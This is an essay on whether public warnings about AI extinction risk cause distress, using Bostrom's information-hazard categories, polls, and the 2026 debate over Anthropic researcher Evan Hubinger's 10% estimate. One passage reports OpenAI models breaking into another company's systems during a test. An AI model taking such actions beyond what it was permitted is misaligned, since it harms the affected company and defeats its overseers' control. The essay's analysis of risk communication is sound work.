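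The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% over the next ten years. He thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also thought current risks were low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

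Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios distract from real issues, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

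Coxon had pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher, replied that such incidents have "generally been security incidents" and that better security practices could address them. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, adds that Dinaburg would not predict the future and thought alignment looked much harder than his own work. Dinaburg's reply is therefore about what to fix first and does not contradict Hubinger's estimate.

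### What polls and therapists reported

From 13 to 15 September, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. SmarterArticles reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Landymore (2026) covered the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But that figure measures how likely people think a catastrophe is, and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

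SmarterArticles also says that the September warnings raised belief in the danger. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% of Americans had said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But the two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 53% and 63% is not evidence of a rise.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) comes closer to measuring feelings. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

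*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told the New York Times that fears about AI now come up regularly in her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. This is good evidence that some people are suffering, but it doesn't show how many, because therapists meet people who have sought help. A client who is anxious about AI may also be worried about work rather than extinction.

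### The dispute over "Death With Dignity"

AI researchers and their readers had argued for years about the effects of grim warnings about AI. On April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post on the forum LessWrong known as "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by how much people improved humanity's very poor odds of survival. Many readers took him seriously despite the date.

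Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that plain speaking might drive some people to desperation. He replied that he had tried for some time not to panic anyone, and it had not worked. One commenter expected his post to harm some readers but still defended publishing it. Another reader said it had moved them to work on the problem. Readers also argued about whether believing in doom damages mental health.

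The same post could easily cause both the harm and the motivation. Comments are a poor way to find out which is more common, because a reader the post left in despair may have closed the page without writing anything.

### Is a disputed probability true information?

Bostrom's category covers only true information, and a grim assessment of AI risk, such as Hubinger's 10%, may not be true. Suppose a woman who has never thought about the subject reads his post, accepts his figure and sleeps badly for a month. Her distress is an example of disappointment hazard if the evidence supports 10%, but if it supports only 1%, most of her distress comes from an error, and the remedy is to correct the figure.

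Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part because he thought the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

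Estimates also differ because people are estimating different things, so neither of the two below contradicts Hubinger's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

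*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the question in the researchers' survey. These answers do little to settle the dispute, because the models learned from what people had already written about it.

Waiting will not settle whether a grim estimate was right. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger may still have been right, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. Similarly, President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, and the peaceful outcome does not show that he was wrong. A prediction made with certainty is easier to refute. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that John von Neumann, an architect of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear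 war and that everyone would die in it. Anyone who despaired over that prediction suffered because of an error.

Even if Hubinger's estimate is wrong, it is true that the head of alignment research at a leading AI company believes the risk is above 10%. If he is also right that the company has no plan for superintelligence, both facts are bad news that could upset people. They could also mislead someone who wrongly assumes that a person in his position must know the odds. Bostrom has a separate category, ideological hazard, for true information that misleads people because of their false beliefs or incomplete knowledge.

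Whether an estimate is bad news also depends on what the listener believed before. On the scale used earlier for the mother and her son, with survival worth 100 and losses counting double, someone who raises their estimate of extinction from 2% to 10% loses 16, while someone who lowers it from 50% to 10% gains 40. Hubinger's post may therefore have reassured a few people whose earlier estimates were higher than his.

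### Would silence spare anyone?

People who never heard a warning about AI would be spared the worry if humanity survived. They would also be spared it if AI killed everyone suddenly, because nobody would be left to receive the bad news. The distress of hearing a warning is therefore not bound to come anyway, so it is not "committed" in Bostrom's sense. In this respect the listener is more like the dying mother than the healthy one. A slow catastrophe would be different because people would have time to realise what was happening.

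One person's silence now prevents little of this harm. Axios reports that Coxon's post had over 110 million views within about a day. Many of those must have been repeat views, but newspapers and broadcasters also carried the story. A researcher who keeps quiet can shield only people who would not otherwise hear the news, such as his young children, though he can also spare his friends from hearing about it repeatedly.

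AI risk also differs greatly from the news in the mother's letter. Her son is already dead, so nothing she does after reading it can save him, but people who hear a warning about extinction might help to prevent it.

### How much distress do warnings cause?

The case for restraint depends partly on how badly warnings upset people, and the evidence on this is weak. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

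Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and nobody in that group lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

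The event probably changed some minds, but the survey had no questions about how people felt. It covered their estimates of the probability, their confidence in those estimates, whether the risk should be a global priority, and their background. Those who raised their estimates may have been frightened, or relieved that somebody was taking the problem seriously. There was no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People who choose to spend an evening on human extinction may also cope with it better than most.

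In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany in January 2025, using 21 statements about fear of AI. People who scored higher also tended to have more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and anxiety (0.34). These correlations are moderate, with AI anxiety statistically accounting for only about 10% to 12% of the variation in symptoms. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the 84 someone would get by answering neutrally every time.

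The survey also has no statement about human extinction. The closest is a fear that AI could get out of control and malfunction. Eight of the statements concern learning to use AI, and others concern laziness, lost jobs and creepy humanoid robots. A translator who expects to lose her job could score high without ever having worried about superintelligence. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) likewise describes a survey in which Americans feared what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they feared climate change.

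The correlations also don't show that hearing about AI makes people depressed, because people who are already anxious may worry more about everything, including AI. To measure disappointment hazard directly, researchers would need a randomised trial of warnings, like the REVEAL trial of genetic results. REVEAL's reassuring findings may not apply to Coxon's post, which also reached very anxious people and had no counsellor to explain it.

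### The case for restraint and the case for candour

Even if most people cope well, someone who favours restraint can argue that warnings upset them needlessly, because they have no power over what AI companies do. Some evidence supports this. *SmarterArticles* reports that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that the organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and harm to jobs and children the most.

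But people can influence policy without marching. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Insiders have more influence. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also argued for a slower pace. Coxon may not have prompted the essay, but warnings do seem to reach some people who can act on them.

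Knowing the risk may also help people plan their lives. Someone who takes a 10% chance of extinction seriously might visit her parents more often or bring forward a trip she had planned for retirement. But the value of such plans depends on the estimate. If she treats extinction as certain and spends her pension, she will be poor in the far more likely event that she survives. Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues had looked at rural property, which would be of little use if AI killed everyone.

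The case for restraint is strongest for vulnerable listeners, such as children and people with severe anxiety. A ten-year-old can't vote on AI policy or change careers, and may not understand that 10% is far from certain. A parent can reasonably wait a few years before raising the subject. This justifies care about whom to tell and when, but it would be a poor reason to keep the assessment from adults who vote.

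Adults might still prefer not to know, as most people in Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's survey did when asked about their own death. Respect for the listener can therefore be a reason to withhold an estimate as well as a reason to share it. A friend can ask before giving his estimate, but a public post gives readers no choice. However, if AI companies may be risking everyone's lives, the people at risk have a strong claim to know, whereas nobody has such a claim to hear the date of their own death.

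Trust is another reason for candour. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If these leaders were found to have played down the risk to spare people's feelings, few would believe they had done it out of kindness, because silence would also have protected their companies' share prices. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Candour can also serve such interests, as those who accused Anthropic of fear marketing suspected, but outsiders can examine a claim more easily when it is public.

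### Dry and vivid warnings

Someone who decides to share a grim assessment still has to choose how to word it. The researchers' survey included a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans!" Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned in the same week that "most people could die". The blunter versions are easier to understand but carry more evocation hazard, because the wording itself can set off fear.

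Dry wording can reduce that extra fear, but it can't make the news less bad. It can also hide how bad the news is, because a tired reader may pass over "severe disempowerment" without realising that it could mean losing control of the future for good. Comparisons can do the same. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* set the figure beside the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. This gives American football fans a feel for the number, but makes extinction sound less serious by comparing it to a sports result.

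Bostrom recommends presenting information in a suitable format and context to reduce distraction hazards and some biasing hazards. He does not suggest this for disappointment hazards, but it seems reasonable there too. A writer discussing AI risk could calmly give the estimate's time limit and conditions, say that other experts disagree, and mention what people are doing about the problem. Bostrom also notes that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to provide more. A reader who sees only "10%" may believe that scientists have measured it, and explaining that it is one man's judgement would correct that.

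### Why Bostrom might favour telling the truth anyway

Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is often to proceed as though it did not exist. Even after counting the harms of information, its benefits may be so great that society invests too little in it. He points out that if a hazard does need a response, people have options short of censorship, such as putting less effort into discovering or spreading certain information. For example, an AI researcher could answer questions about extinction without posting about it every day.

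Attempts to suppress a grim assessment can also backfire, just as trying to ban a book can increase its sales. If Anthropic had ordered Hubinger to delete his post, the order would probably have alarmed people more than the post did.

Bostrom also suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech and inquiry may be norm hazard, an information hazard in which information upsets the shared expectations that a useful social norm depends on. He argues that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that convenient exceptions could weaken them. Suppose safety researchers agreed to describe a 10% risk as negligible to protect anxious readers. Once the public found out, it would have little reason to believe them when they said a new model was safe, even if they were right.

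According to this argument, warnings will make some readers suffer, but a society in which experts shade the truth may be worse for everyone. Bostrom says only "perhaps", however, and he does not estimate how much damage an exception would do. At the end of his paper, he presents a case for openness and a case for restricting some research, without choosing between them.

The argument is also stronger against lying than against keeping quiet. Most people accept that a doctor need not mention every remote danger to a frightened patient, and this has not destroyed trust in medicine. An AI researcher can likewise avoid bringing up extinction at a birthday party. If a worried friend asks what he thinks the chances are, he can ask whether she really wants a number, but he should not give her a false one.
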